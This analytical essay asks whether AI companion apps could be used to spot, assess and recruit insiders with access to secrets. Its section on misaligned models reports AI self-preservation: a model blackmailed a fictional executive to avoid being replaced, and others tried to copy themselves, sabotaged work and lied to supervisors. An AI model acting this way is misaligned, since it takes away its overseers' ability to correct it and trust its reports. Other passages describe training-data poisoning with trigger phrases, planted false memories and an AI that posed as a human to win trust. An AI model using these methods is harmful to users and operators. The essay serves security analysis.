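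Velez and colleagues attribute the difference largely to a lack of opportunities to bring up a basic income. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, and the share eventually reached 60%. However, a lack of opportunities can't be the whole explanation. If the entire effect came from that 60%, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A few passing remarks probably don't persuade people much.

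A companion would give its controller more openings for some purposes, such as encouraging a grievance. People rarely bring up a basic income, but they often complain to companions about work, money and unfair treatment. The participants had also spent 12 weeks with what was still an assistant, and few are likely to have loved it. The experiment therefore shows that familiarity doesn't make weak arguments powerful, but not what attachment would do.

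Even years of good or bad advice may not change a companion's influence over its user much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that an assistant's past helpfulness made it more persuasive only if participants received feedback on it. Without feedback, helpful and unhelpful assistants were about equally persuasive. Companion users seldom get clear feedback. For example, a user who takes advice about a quarrel with a sister can't check whether different advice would have worked better.

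Users may not need to like a companion for it to influence them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked to one chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgements and another that didn't. They rated the two about equally likeable and convincing. According to the paper, this suggests they didn't notice the influence, although they may have noticed and not minded.

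Kirk and colleagues come closest to measuring compliance in a warmer relationship, because they asked participants about acting on the AI's advice as well as wanting to discuss problems with it. The warm versions raised this measure of reliance by less than three points, but it was almost nine points higher among participants who discussed emotional subjects than among those who debated politics. People may follow a chatbot's advice more when they bring it personal problems, however warm it is. But the researchers didn't test whether attached users were easier to persuade. Apart from a small experiment that imitated a romance scam, researchers don't seem to have combined an intimate relationship with a request the user might want to refuse.

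### Propaganda through companions

Some writers worry less about recruitment than about states using companions to influence the public. E-International Relations calls this "intimate propaganda". In one of its hypothetical examples, a Russian-made companion offers mental health support while gently presenting the war in Ukraine as a defence against NATO. Nobody outside the conversation could see the message or rebut it. A user whom the companion had helped through a divorce might also refuse to believe it was serving a foreign government.

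The basic income experiment is evidence against the subtle version of this plan. Taiwan probably comes up even less often with a companion than the economy does with an assistant, and a companion that kept mentioning it would risk being found out. For example, in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the behavior soon became public.

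A state would probably do better to wait until users asked about Taiwan and then answer at length, since open conversations change opinions. Even small effects could be useful. If a companion service with ten million users changed the views of one in 100, that would be 100,000 people, enough to matter in a close election. A recruiter can't benefit from small changes in the same way, because making 100 employees slightly less loyal doesn't produce a spy.

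### Jaswant Singh Chail and Jonathan Gavalas

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created a companion called Sarai on Replika, and they had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual. Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act and two other charges. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

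According to the sentencing remarks, Chail formed his intention before the relationship began. He wanted revenge for British troops' 1919 massacre of Indians at Amritsar, and he had already applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. The judge also found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic.

When Chail told Sarai, his AI companion, that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he said that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise", and it later assured him that he could do it. These messages are on record, but nobody can establish whether Chail would have stayed at home without them. They may have strengthened his resolve, and at the very least Sarai did not discourage him when he told it about his plan. His case resembles that of the analyst with a grievance, except that Sarai was agreeing with a plan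 to kill someone.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father sued Google in a California federal court in March 2026, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had drawn Gavalas into the delusion that it was conscious and was his wife. According to the lawsuit, Gavalas had begun using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary things like shopping and planning trips. His father says the later missions came from Gemini and that Gavalas did not have them in mind when he started using it.

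The lawsuit alleges that Gemini told Gavalas that federal agents were watching him and that his father was working for a foreign intelligence service. It also alleges that in late September Gemini sent him, armed with knives, to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. No truck came. Days later, his father says, Gemini encouraged him to believe that he could join it by leaving his body.

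Google responded that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that it had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The company acknowledged that its models aren't perfect. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can give a warning in one message and return to the story in the next. Gavalas's death is undisputed, but the claim that Gemini caused it remains an allegation, and plaintiffs naturally quote the messages that support their case. A court would also have to consider what else was happening in Gavalas's life and how much he had shaped the story himself.

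If the allegations are true, they are the strongest evidence that a chatbot relationship can lead someone to a dangerous, unplanned act. Nobody has suggested that a hostile party was directing either Gemini or Sarai, so the cases don't show that a controller could cause such an act deliberately. A recruiter would also need a different kind of user. An insider has to keep a job, pass security checks and behave normally around colleagues, which would be difficult for someone who believes that federal agents are following them to protect a secret marriage to an AI.

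## Who could control a companion

Google and Replika's operator ran Gemini and Sarai as ordinary commercial products. The third premise requires someone hostile to gain control of a product like these. An operator can both read the conversations and steer them, but a state, an intruder or the author of a persona may be able to do only one of these.

### The operator and whoever buys it

An operator writes the system prompt, chooses or trains the model, and keeps the account details and transcripts. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). An employee with access to such an archive could search it for "security clearance" without the users knowing. Encryption between the phone and the server doesn't prevent this, because the model can only reply to readable text.

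The operator can also change a companion for everybody or for one user, because its software assembles a separate prompt for every reply. When Replika lost its erotic roleplay in 2023, users noticed at once because the change was drastic and affected everyone together. If an operator instructed one user's companion to start asking about that user's job, the user could not confirm the change with other users. The operator's own engineers would be most likely to find the altered instructions.

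A company's controls on its chatbot's instructions can fail. xAI blamed Grok's "white genocide" remarks on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt. Someone with access had evidently got past the company's review process. The change came to light quickly because Grok was replying in public and the subject was bizarre. A similar change to a companion would probably be harder to notice, because its replies are private and a question about someone's day at work seems ordinary.

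Users can't find out who reads their conversations by asking the companion. In October 2026 the US Justice Department quoted a Character.AI chatbot that described itself as "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without permission. The department called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and said it suggested that the company could sell at least some users' chats (Smalley 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). A persona posing as a therapist made a similar promise to two consumer groups that tested the service (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The models probably produced these promises because discreet friends and therapists talk that way, but the promises would mislead an insider who believed them as much as a deliberate lie would.

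The Justice Department was involved because Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy that month and was looking for a buyer. On 13 November somebody incorporated a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, and the next day Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder for the consumer app and its data, at $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required it to disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The data came from more than 21 million American accounts. *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that, besides the chats, it included locations, IP addresses (which identify the network a device is using) and the company's internal risk scores. The deal put no privacy limits on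 the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected. On 2 December the same bidder won the auction with more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the service and needs the chats so users can keep their histories, and that the deal excludes under-18s' accounts. A hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court has ordered a privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

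These reports don't connect the buyer to any foreign government. The buyer would get the archive, the models and the power to write system prompts, so it could read old conversations and continue them. Any large intelligence service could afford the opening bid, which came to less than 50 cents per American account. But a front company would have had to get past a judge, 42 attorneys general and many journalists. Buying a small, little-known app would attract much less attention.

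An intelligence service could also build its own companion. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a developer named Campo, who, working alone, launched a companion service called Seewa AI in March. By the interview, it had nearly 400 users, around 5,000 messages and roughly $100 a month in revenue. A one-person operation has no colleague to notice a suspicious instruction, but one this small also has little information to collect. About four million Americans, or roughly one adult in 65, hold a security clearance. Even if all 400 users were typical American adults, only about six would have one. A hostile operator would need a popular app or a way to draw the right people to an obscure one.

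### States with power over an operator

Chinese law gives the state broad powers to demand help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep secret what they know about it, and it allows intelligence agencies to ask them for assistance. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty covers data held abroad by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. But a company in Shanghai would find it very hard to refuse a demand, because it couldn't expect an independent court to take its side.

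The United States has strong powers too, especially over foreigners' data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008 and has to renew periodically, lets the government order American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target. Companies can challenge these orders in court, and prosecutors normally need a warrant to get the content of an American's private messages. Those protections would do less for a German official who confides in an American chatbot. Both governments can obtain records in secret, so for that official the two countries differ mainly in how far courts and the press restrain the government.

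A government that can legally demand a company's records can't necessarily force it to change its product. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel such work. Since August 2023, China has openly required generative AI services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". This limits what companions in China can say, but a general rule about content is very different from a secret instruction to befriend a particular engineer.

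Talkie, a companion app popular in America, is owned by the Chinese company MiniMax. Usher estimates that it has 11 million American users. If that is right, some of them probably have access to secrets. A Chinese agency could press MiniMax for their conversations, though its success would depend on where the company keeps the records and which staff can open them. Neither Usher nor FDD cites a case of the Chinese government obtaining Talkie's conversations or changing its replies.

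Ownership alone has alarmed American officials. In 2019 they got the Chinese games company Kunlun to agree to sell Grindr, a dating app that held users' messages, locations and HIV status, though they did not publicly accuse Kunlun of misusing the data.

A state that neither owns a companion's operator nor has legal power over it can recruit one of its employees. American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with looking up users' account details for Saudi Arabia, which wanted to identify its critics. One of them, Ali Alzabarah, had accessed the data of more than 6,000 accounts, according to prosecutors, and left for Saudi Arabia before they could arrest him. A jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. An engineer at a companion service would be a similar target and could supply far more intimate material. The operator would probably have the best chance of catching such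 a person by checking its access logs, because users would see nothing unusual.

### Intruders

Stealing conversations from a companion service can take very little skill. In August 2025 researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found an unprotected server carrying messages from two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) reports that the apps had more than 400,000 users. Fox News reports that the leak exposed over 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos. Heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* reports that anyone with the right link could read all of it until mid-September, and that users' IP addresses and spending were also visible.

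The IP addresses and spending could be as useful to a recruiter as the messages. An address belonging to a ministry or defence contractor would point to a possible insider, and heavy spending on a companion might suggest attachment, debt or both. The researchers' discovery doesn't show whether someone less scrupulous had already copied the conversations.

In September 2024, an intruder stole data from Muah.AI, a service that offers AI girlfriends. The stolen files contained about 1.9 million email addresses and users' prompts, many of them sexual. An email address often includes a person's real name, so a thief could link a sexual prompt to a particular employee without reading any conversations.

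In March 2026 the security firm Oversecured audited 17 companion apps on Google Play, which together served more than 150 million people. *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (Williams, 2026) reports that an attacker could find a route to users' stored conversations in ten of the apps. Six had critical flaws that could give direct access to chat data. The firm was looking for weaknesses, so these figures don't show how many of the apps criminals or spies had entered.

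Many of these apps are "wrappers", which take a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Google and add a personality, an interface and a way to pay. Oversecured's *That AI you confide in may be an open book* reports that all the flaws were in this added layer. A user may therefore trust a famous company's model while depending on the security of a developer they have never heard of. General-purpose chatbot apps have the same problem. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that Chat & Ask AI, which claims more than 50 million users, left hundreds of millions of private messages exposed.

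To tamper with a companion, an intruder would have to change the text that the operator's software gives the model or the text that the user sees, which requires more than the ability to read a database. If the intruder added a false memory, the software could include it in later conversations, and the model would treat it as something the user had said. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an outsider could plant false memories in ChatGPT. A change to the system prompt could alter the companion's whole purpose.

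Oversecured found a flaw that would let a malicious app on the user's phone place fake messages in the companion's chat window, where the user would think the companion had sent them. The operator might not notice, because messages added on the phone needn't pass through its servers. Oversecured did not report seeing the flaw used in an attack. A thief can copy a database in a single intrusion, but steering a relationship requires keeping access for weeks without contradicting what the real companion says, which gives the user and the operator more chances to notice.

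### Persona authors

Character.AI users can create characters and publish them for other people to talk to (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The creator decides how the character behaves and can disguise its purpose. This doesn't require much skill. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, a system prompt was enough to turn an ordinary chatbot into one that collected personal information.

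Writing a persona doesn't let its author read users' replies. Character.AI tells users that a character's creator can't see their conversations with it. A persona could ask thousands of people where they work, but the replies would go to the platform's operator. To get them, the author would have to make the persona send people elsewhere, such as to a messaging account, or use a platform that can connect characters to outside software. The user or the platform's moderators could notice either step. A persona that only encouraged anger or disloyalty wouldn't need to send anything back, so this kind of control suits propaganda better than espionage.

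Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, wrote in January 2024 that a Character.AI character presenting itself as a leader of Islamic State had tried to recruit him. Hall had gone looking for such characters. Nobody established that the group was involved, and the character's creator may have been a teenager with no ties to it. The incident shows that a persona that tries to recruit users can get onto a large platform. A persona that hid its allegiance, for example by posing as a sympathetic former soldier, would be harder for moderators to distinguish from harmless characters.

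### A model with aims of its own

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) argue that security officials should treat such a system much like an untrustworthy employee. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". An AI insider might act on its own or because an outsider had manipulated it, and it might become harmful before or after an organisation started using it.

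*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the American government. It argues that AI models now have the access that makes someone an insider. The US military runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. The paper also argues that models can misuse such access, since in experiments they have leaked information, sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves and lied to the people supervising them. It concludes that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders, although existing security programmes were designed only for people.

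The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model may behave differently in use than in an experiment designed to provoke it. Martin and Mercer describe a model that traded shares on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager, but they also explain how this could happen without anything like human deceit. They note that few people are looking for AI insiders, so the small number of known cases isn't very reassuring. But it also isn't evidence that there are hidden cases.

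An AI insider also differs from an AI that influences a human insider. A model that can open classified files could leak them without persuading anybody. A companion on an army captain's private phone has no such access, so it can learn or do something harmful only through the captain. Most research on misaligned AI as an insider risk concerns models with direct access, so it provides little evidence about whether a companion would try to turn its user against an employer.

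In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company, and the messages showed that an executive was planning to replace it and was having an affair. In 96% of runs, the model used the affair to blackmail him. It used intimate information to coerce an insider, as a recruiter might. But the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, and the executive was fictional. There is also no obvious reason for a companion to seek a defence secret. An aim such as keeping the user talking is much more plausible, and could do harm without involving espionage.

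Both kinds of risk could arise in a workplace assistant. Some people on the Reddit forum for AI relationships first used their chatbot for work, and a few of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users may also start confiding in it. A misaligned model there would have its own access to government information as well as a user who trusted it. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI could get more access by telling a manager that it needed it to do its job. A manager who was fond of the AI might be more willing to agree, though nobody seems to have tested this.

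A model can read whatever its software supplies, but it can change only its own replies unless somebody has given it tools such as email. A user might recognise crude pressure. An operator would have a better chance of spotting a pattern across many conversations, but could easily attribute it to a badly written prompt or a tendency to flatter when the cause was the model's own aim.

### Delusions as a weapon

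An adversary might also use AI to impair an insider's judgement. Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer examined this possibility for RAND, an American research institute, in *Manipulating Minds*, a report on what the press calls AI-induced psychosis. The term covers cases in which a chatbot appears to cause or strengthen delusions, and is not a medical diagnosis. The report identified 49 documented cases, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*.

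The leading explanation is a loop in which the user voices a strange belief, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user returns with a stronger version of it. In principle, an adversary could start or speed up this loop. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis* describes two methods from the RAND report. One is to taint a model's training data. The report suggests that controlling just 0.1% of that data might be enough to make the model give false information. The other is to target a single intelligence officer by cutting them off from other people, filling their social media with conspiracy theories and encouraging them to use AI more and more.

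Tainted data can put falsehoods into chatbots. HSToday reports that Swedish researchers invented a disease, which several models then described as real. But repeating a false fact is very different from causing a psychosis. Even 0.1% of a model's training data is a huge amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, so 0.1% would be about 15 billion. An attacker may need far less for a narrower effect. In an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Neither method targets a particular analyst in a particular agency, because everyone who uses the model gets the same tainted version.

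The targeted campaign would solve that problem, but it requires controlling much of what one person sees for a long time. An adversary with that much control might prefer to use it for ordinary recruitment. A visibly deluded officer would probably lose access to secrets, so inducing delusions makes more sense for disabling somebody important or provoking a violent act than for obtaining information.

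Treyger and colleagues call the evidence sparse and uneven, and say it can't confirm that the loop causes the delusions. Most of the people affected already had mental health problems or delusions, although a minority might not have. The researchers expect the most plausible cases to be accidental, few and not concentrated among people who could affect national security. They worry more about a deliberate attack on selected people, or about a severely misaligned future AI, but think technical, biological, commercial and strategic obstacles would limit both. One commercial obstacle is that developers are already trying to make their models less likely to reinforce delusions.

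### Evidence of reading and evidence of steering

There is strong evidence that outsiders can read companion conversations. Anyone could have read Chattee's messages for weeks, and thieves took data from Muah.AI. Showing that someone had covertly steered a companion for espionage would require different evidence, such as an instruction that appeared only in the accounts of people who worked at defence companies, along with records of who added it and where the answers went. It isn't enough that a companion asks about work, flatters its user or refuses to say goodbye, since ordinary commercial companions do all three.

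| Controller | What it can read | What it can change | Who might notice | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | All stored conversations and account details | Persona, memories and model, for one user or everyone | Its own staff; users, if the change is large | Sale of Character.AI with its adult users' chats; unauthorised change to Grok's instructions |
| State | Whatever the operator or a recruited employee hands over | Whatever it can make the operator change | Operator's staff, courts or journalists | Saudi agents looking up Twitter accounts; none cited for a companion |
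| Intruder | Whatever the breach exposes | Memories, instructions or displayed messages, if the access allows it | Security researchers or the operator; users, if replies seem odd | Muah.AI theft and the Chattee and GiMe leak; tampering shown as a weakness |
| Persona author | Usually nothing, unless the persona sends users or data elsewhere | The persona's character and aims | Moderators, or users it directs elsewhere | Islamic State persona on Character.AI, with no proven link to the group |
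| Model itself | The text its software supplies, and files if it has access | Its own replies, and other systems if it has tools | Operator's monitoring; users, if the pressure is crude | Blackmail of a fictional executive in an experiment |

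## Whether an AI companion could recruit an insider

No public case shows an AI companion recruiting an insider, and the people who warn about it cite none. The essay by Guillory and colleagues describes a hypothetical applicant who is in love with a chatbot. Chail and Gavalas had relationships with chatbots, but neither was an insider.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Companion apps have had large audiences for only a few years, and espionage often takes longer than that to become public. With no case to examine, the evidence for the fourth premise (that a hostile party can turn disclosure and compliance into secrets or betrayal) and the fifth (that this is worth doing) has to come from related activities, and the most useful comes from romance scams.

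### An AI that posed as a friend

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer befriends a stranger by text for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. This resembles how an intelligence officer develops and recruits an agent, though the scammer wants money rather than secrets. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside these scams, mainly in compounds in South-East Asia. Of the workers, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

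Scammers divide the work much as an intelligence service might. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% looked for targets and built their trust. They asked early about a target's job, family and daily schedule, and dropped anyone who seemed poor or kept expressing doubts. Once a target trusted them, a senior specialist took over and tried to get the money, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work.

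All 34 people whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards had used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. The researchers expect automation to spread as prices fall, but think people will still handle the final stage. Scammers don't trust junior staff with that stage either, so the handover reflects how difficult the final request is rather than a particular weakness of AI.

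To test whether an AI could build the necessary trust, the researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and its wider networks. They told the volunteers they would each text two people on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person from the university with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made typing mistakes, paused before answering and sometimes messaged first. Both offered friendship, not romance. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

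By the end, participants trusted the AI more than the human. If people trusted the two equally, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. It also scored higher for reliability, but that difference could easily be due to chance. One participant called talking to the AI "almost addictive".

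On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the 22 participants (about ten people) and the humans persuaded 18% (about four). Because every participant received both requests, the statistical significance of the difference depends on how many people installed both apps. The difference would be just significant by the usual test (p = 0.03) if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, but not if any of them didn't.

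The AI and the humans also recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle game respectively, so some participants may have found one more useful. The humans were beginners doing the task as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice. Installing a harmless app is also a very small favour. The trial shows that an AI from early 2025 could compete with a lightly trained person at making friends by text, but it is poor evidence about how often either could get someone to do something dangerous.

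The most important difference from an AI companion is that participants thought both partners were human, whereas companion users know they are talking to an AI. One participant suspected the AI partner of using AI to write its messages, but believed its excuse that it was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 could tell which, and one wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". The German students who knew their partner was an AI felt less close to it, so the trial may exaggerate the trust a companion would earn in a week. But companion users may have years to become attached. The trial is better evidence about an AI posing as a stranger online, which is what SCSP described, than about Replika or Talkie.

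### From spotting to handling

The five stages of recruitment describe what a case officer does, while Guillory and colleagues' six-stage model starts from the user's experience. They call it the ATHENA kill chain, "kill chain" being a military term for the steps leading to an attack. An AI first gains access to someone's daily routine, perhaps as a free companion. It earns trust by being accurate and caring, then hooks the user with a reward such as affection. Next, it entices or enrages them by amplifying their feelings, and normalises a new view of what is true or right. In the last stage, action, the user might buy something, join a protest or leak data.

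| Recruitment stage | What a companion could do | Closest evidence | Nearest ATHENA stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | Record that a user has a relevant job | People told prying chatbots their job titles in Zhan's trial | None |
| Assess | Collect signs of debt, resentment or loneliness | Human scammers screen targets with similar questions | None |
| Develop | Offer company every day and make small requests | Trust and app installations in Gressel's trial | Trust, hook, entice or enrage, normalise |
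| Recruit | Ask the user to supply secrets | None involving a serious risk to the person asked | Action |
| Handle | Ask follow-up questions and keep the user calm | Hanssen's attachment to human handlers he knew through letters | None |

The two models overlap mainly at the development stage. ATHENA has no stage for choosing someone with secrets or checking that they have them. Guillory and colleagues also apply it to propaganda and radicalisation, for which almost any user is a suitable target. ATHENA ends when the user acts, but an intelligence service usually wants an agent to keep supplying secrets for years.

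Guillory and colleagues propose ATHENA but report no test of it. They have no data on how many users move from one stage to the next, or on whether the stages happen in that order. Chail wanted to kill the Queen before he created Sarai, and chatbots got people to sign petitions after about seven minutes, without any lasting relationship. To test the model, researchers could follow new companion users for a year and measure their trust, attachment and grievances every month. If ATHENA is right, trust should usually rise before attachment, and both should rise before any change in what users are willing to do.

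Spotting potential recruits is hard for a companion because it has to wait for them to sign up, and users may not tell the truth about themselves. Many people use companion apps for fiction. If one user in 100 pretends to be a spy or a weapons scientist, and another one in 100 really has useful access, half of the apparent insiders are made up. A defence contractor's IP address would help to identify the real ones, but only if they opened the app at work.

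Assessment has a related weakness, because a companion can collect someone's complaints and boasts but can't easily check them. In his article on espionage and AI, Mulligan warns that language models will help people with impressive job titles invent intelligence and sell it. A companion's controller could also receive false secrets from users who don't intend fraud but want to please the companion or keep a story going. Mulligan describes a system that identified liars with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse elsewhere. The system relies on faces and eye movements, which a companion can't see in a text chat.

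The evidence is strongest for the development stage. Of Burkett's six principles of influence, a companion can certainly use liking. It can also invite reciprocation by sharing confidences and build commitment through small requests. But it can't take someone to Las Vegas, as Kuo did with Bergersen, or arrange a visa. It also has little authority. When Cherkashin promised to protect Ames, he had the KGB behind him, but a companion making the same promise would have to explain who would provide the protection.

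A request for secrets would also need a reason. Slater's contact said she was living in a country at war, which explained why she wanted to know about Russian targets. Keyser's lover was supposedly doing graduate research. Users know that an AI companion has no country or career, so a question about missiles would seem like part of a game or a sign that something was wrong. A user who took it for a game might well make up the answer.

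Helping with work gives a companion a more believable reason to ask for information, as Zhang's trial suggested. An engineer who asks for help with a report may paste part of it into the chat, and the companion could reasonably reply that it needs to see more. This is elicitation rather than recruitment, because the engineer hasn't agreed to do anything for anyone.

If a user agreed to spy, a companion would have some advantages as a handler. It would answer at any hour, and it wouldn't fall silent for weeks as Hanssen's handlers did. But its operator would store a transcript of the crime, and prosecutors built much of the indictment against Slater from similar messages. A software update might change the companion's personality, or the company might go bankrupt, as Character.AI did. SCSP also points out that someone risking their life may strongly need direct human contact. If they learned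 they had taken the risk for a machine, they might stop cooperating or turn against the intelligence service.

### What former intelligence officers expect

Adam Leslie, who worked in Australian intelligence, and Aaron Brown, a former CIA case officer, wrote SCSP's *Digital Case Officer*, according to the Intel at the Edge podcast episode *Can AIs Be Good Spies?* The paper opens with an imagined day in 2028. An AI system called MARA identifies a researcher at a foreign ministry who has posted anonymous complaints about research ethics and seems frustrated and withdrawn. With a case officer's permission, MARA poses as another specialist on a technical message board. After about a week, the researcher agrees to keep talking and suggests a secure way to do it. The case officer then takes over and meets him in person, posing as a corporate recruiter, while MARA prompts her through a wearable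 device.

SCSP says a language model wrote this scenario, so it is an illustration, not a forecast based on trials. It makes the researcher look very easy to recruit. A person who criticises their employer anonymously is probably careful, and might find a friendly new contact suspicious. In the scenario, the machine handles many early conversations and a person takes over the few that seem promising. That division of work is plausible, though, because it matches what Gressel and colleagues found in scam compounds.

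SCSP wants a human officer to approve the choice of target, the decision to recruit and any dangerous task, partly for moral reasons. For example, it says an AI pretending to love a target could exceed the acceptable limits of deception. But SCSP is advising American agencies, and a hostile service might not share these scruples. A service without them would keep a human in charge only if it thought a human would do the job better.

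The paper also reviews what America's adversaries were doing with AI by 2025. North Korean hackers used language models to research think tanks and write deceptive emails to experts on Korea. Iranian operatives had posed online as Israeli job recruiters, and Iran was using AI to write more convincing messages. Russian propagandists had largely given up AI-generated content because it was poor or easy to expose. In all these examples, people used AI to do research or produce content, and none involved a long relationship between a target and a machine.

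More recent reports describe similar uses. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes a network that used ChatGPT during Chinese business hours to translate messages that looked like attempts to deceive their recipients. In some messages, the senders claimed to work for organisations concerned with geopolitics. Carrier Management (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had asked for information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings and had written emails to state-level officials. AI seems to have helped with spotting and first contact in these cases, but neither report describes a successful recruitment.

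Mulligan agrees that AI will help case officers persuade people. A case officer preparing for a meeting could give a language model the agent's social media posts, the agency's reports and background on current events. The model would suggest what language to use, which subjects to avoid, how to answer likely objections and even what to wear. It could also give advice during the meeting through a hidden earpiece. In this account the AI advises the case officer, and the agent deals only with a human.

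Mulligan also argues that AI will make human sources more valuable, partly because it makes satellite imagery, intercepted messages and other technical intelligence cheaper for everyone, so having it gives a country less of an advantage. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses. Gamblers who used statistics in the 1980s made fortunes, but once all serious gamblers had the same statistics, the advantage again came from intuition. Similarly, a source who knows what a foreign leader intends could be worth more when every country has good satellite pictures.

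AI can also fill electronic channels with false information. Mulligan imagines a country that makes ten fake phone calls for every important real one. An eavesdropper would hear them all without knowing which was real, but a human agent might know. Finally, as faked voices and messages become common, people will probably trust electronic communication less, which would give spies more reason to exchange material in person or leave it in hiding places.

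Mulligan argues that a rational person should discount a message that might come from a machine built to persuade, which counts against recruitment through a companion. But he is describing how people ought to react, and Hackenburg's participants were poor at noticing false claims.

As human sources become more valuable, hostile services have a stronger motive to try new ways of recruiting insiders, including AI companions. That motive doesn't show that companions would work. In Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work* (2026), Mulligan says that human intelligence will need "a real, essential human element" for the foreseeable future. He was a CIA officer from 2008 to 2014, so he knows what recruitment involves, but this is his judgement and hasn't been tested by experiment.

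### How many users might be worth the trouble

Nobody knows how many companion users could supply useful secrets. A calculation with invented rates can still show which unknowns matter. Suppose a hostile service can read all the conversations on a companion app with 2,000,000 users:

| Step | Assumed rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the app | – | 2,000,000 |
| Have useful access | 1% | 20,000 |
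| Are attached to their companion | 10% | 2,000 |
| Discuss their work with it | 20% | 400 |
| Say something useful | 5% | 20 |

All four rates are assumptions. The first is a little lower than the share of American adults with a security clearance, but that share includes many people who know nothing a foreign service wants and leaves out many engineers who know a great deal. The third may be too low, since most people who confide in anyone eventually mention their job.

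The estimate multiplies the rates together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, and small changes in several have a large combined effect. With rates of 0.3%, 3%, 10% and 2%, the app would probably not contain a single useful person, while with 2%, 20%, 40% and 10% it would contain 320. The estimate of 20 is therefore too uncertain to show whether the method is worthless or one of the best sources a service has.

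The last rate depends on what counts as useful. If it has to be a classified fact, even 5% may be far too high. If a gambling debt or a colleague's drinking problem counts, the rate could be 50%, which gives 200 people. The calculation also leaves out users who aren't attached, who outnumber attached users nine to one. They probably say less about work, but if they talked about it as freely, the total at the 5% rate would rise from 20 to 200.

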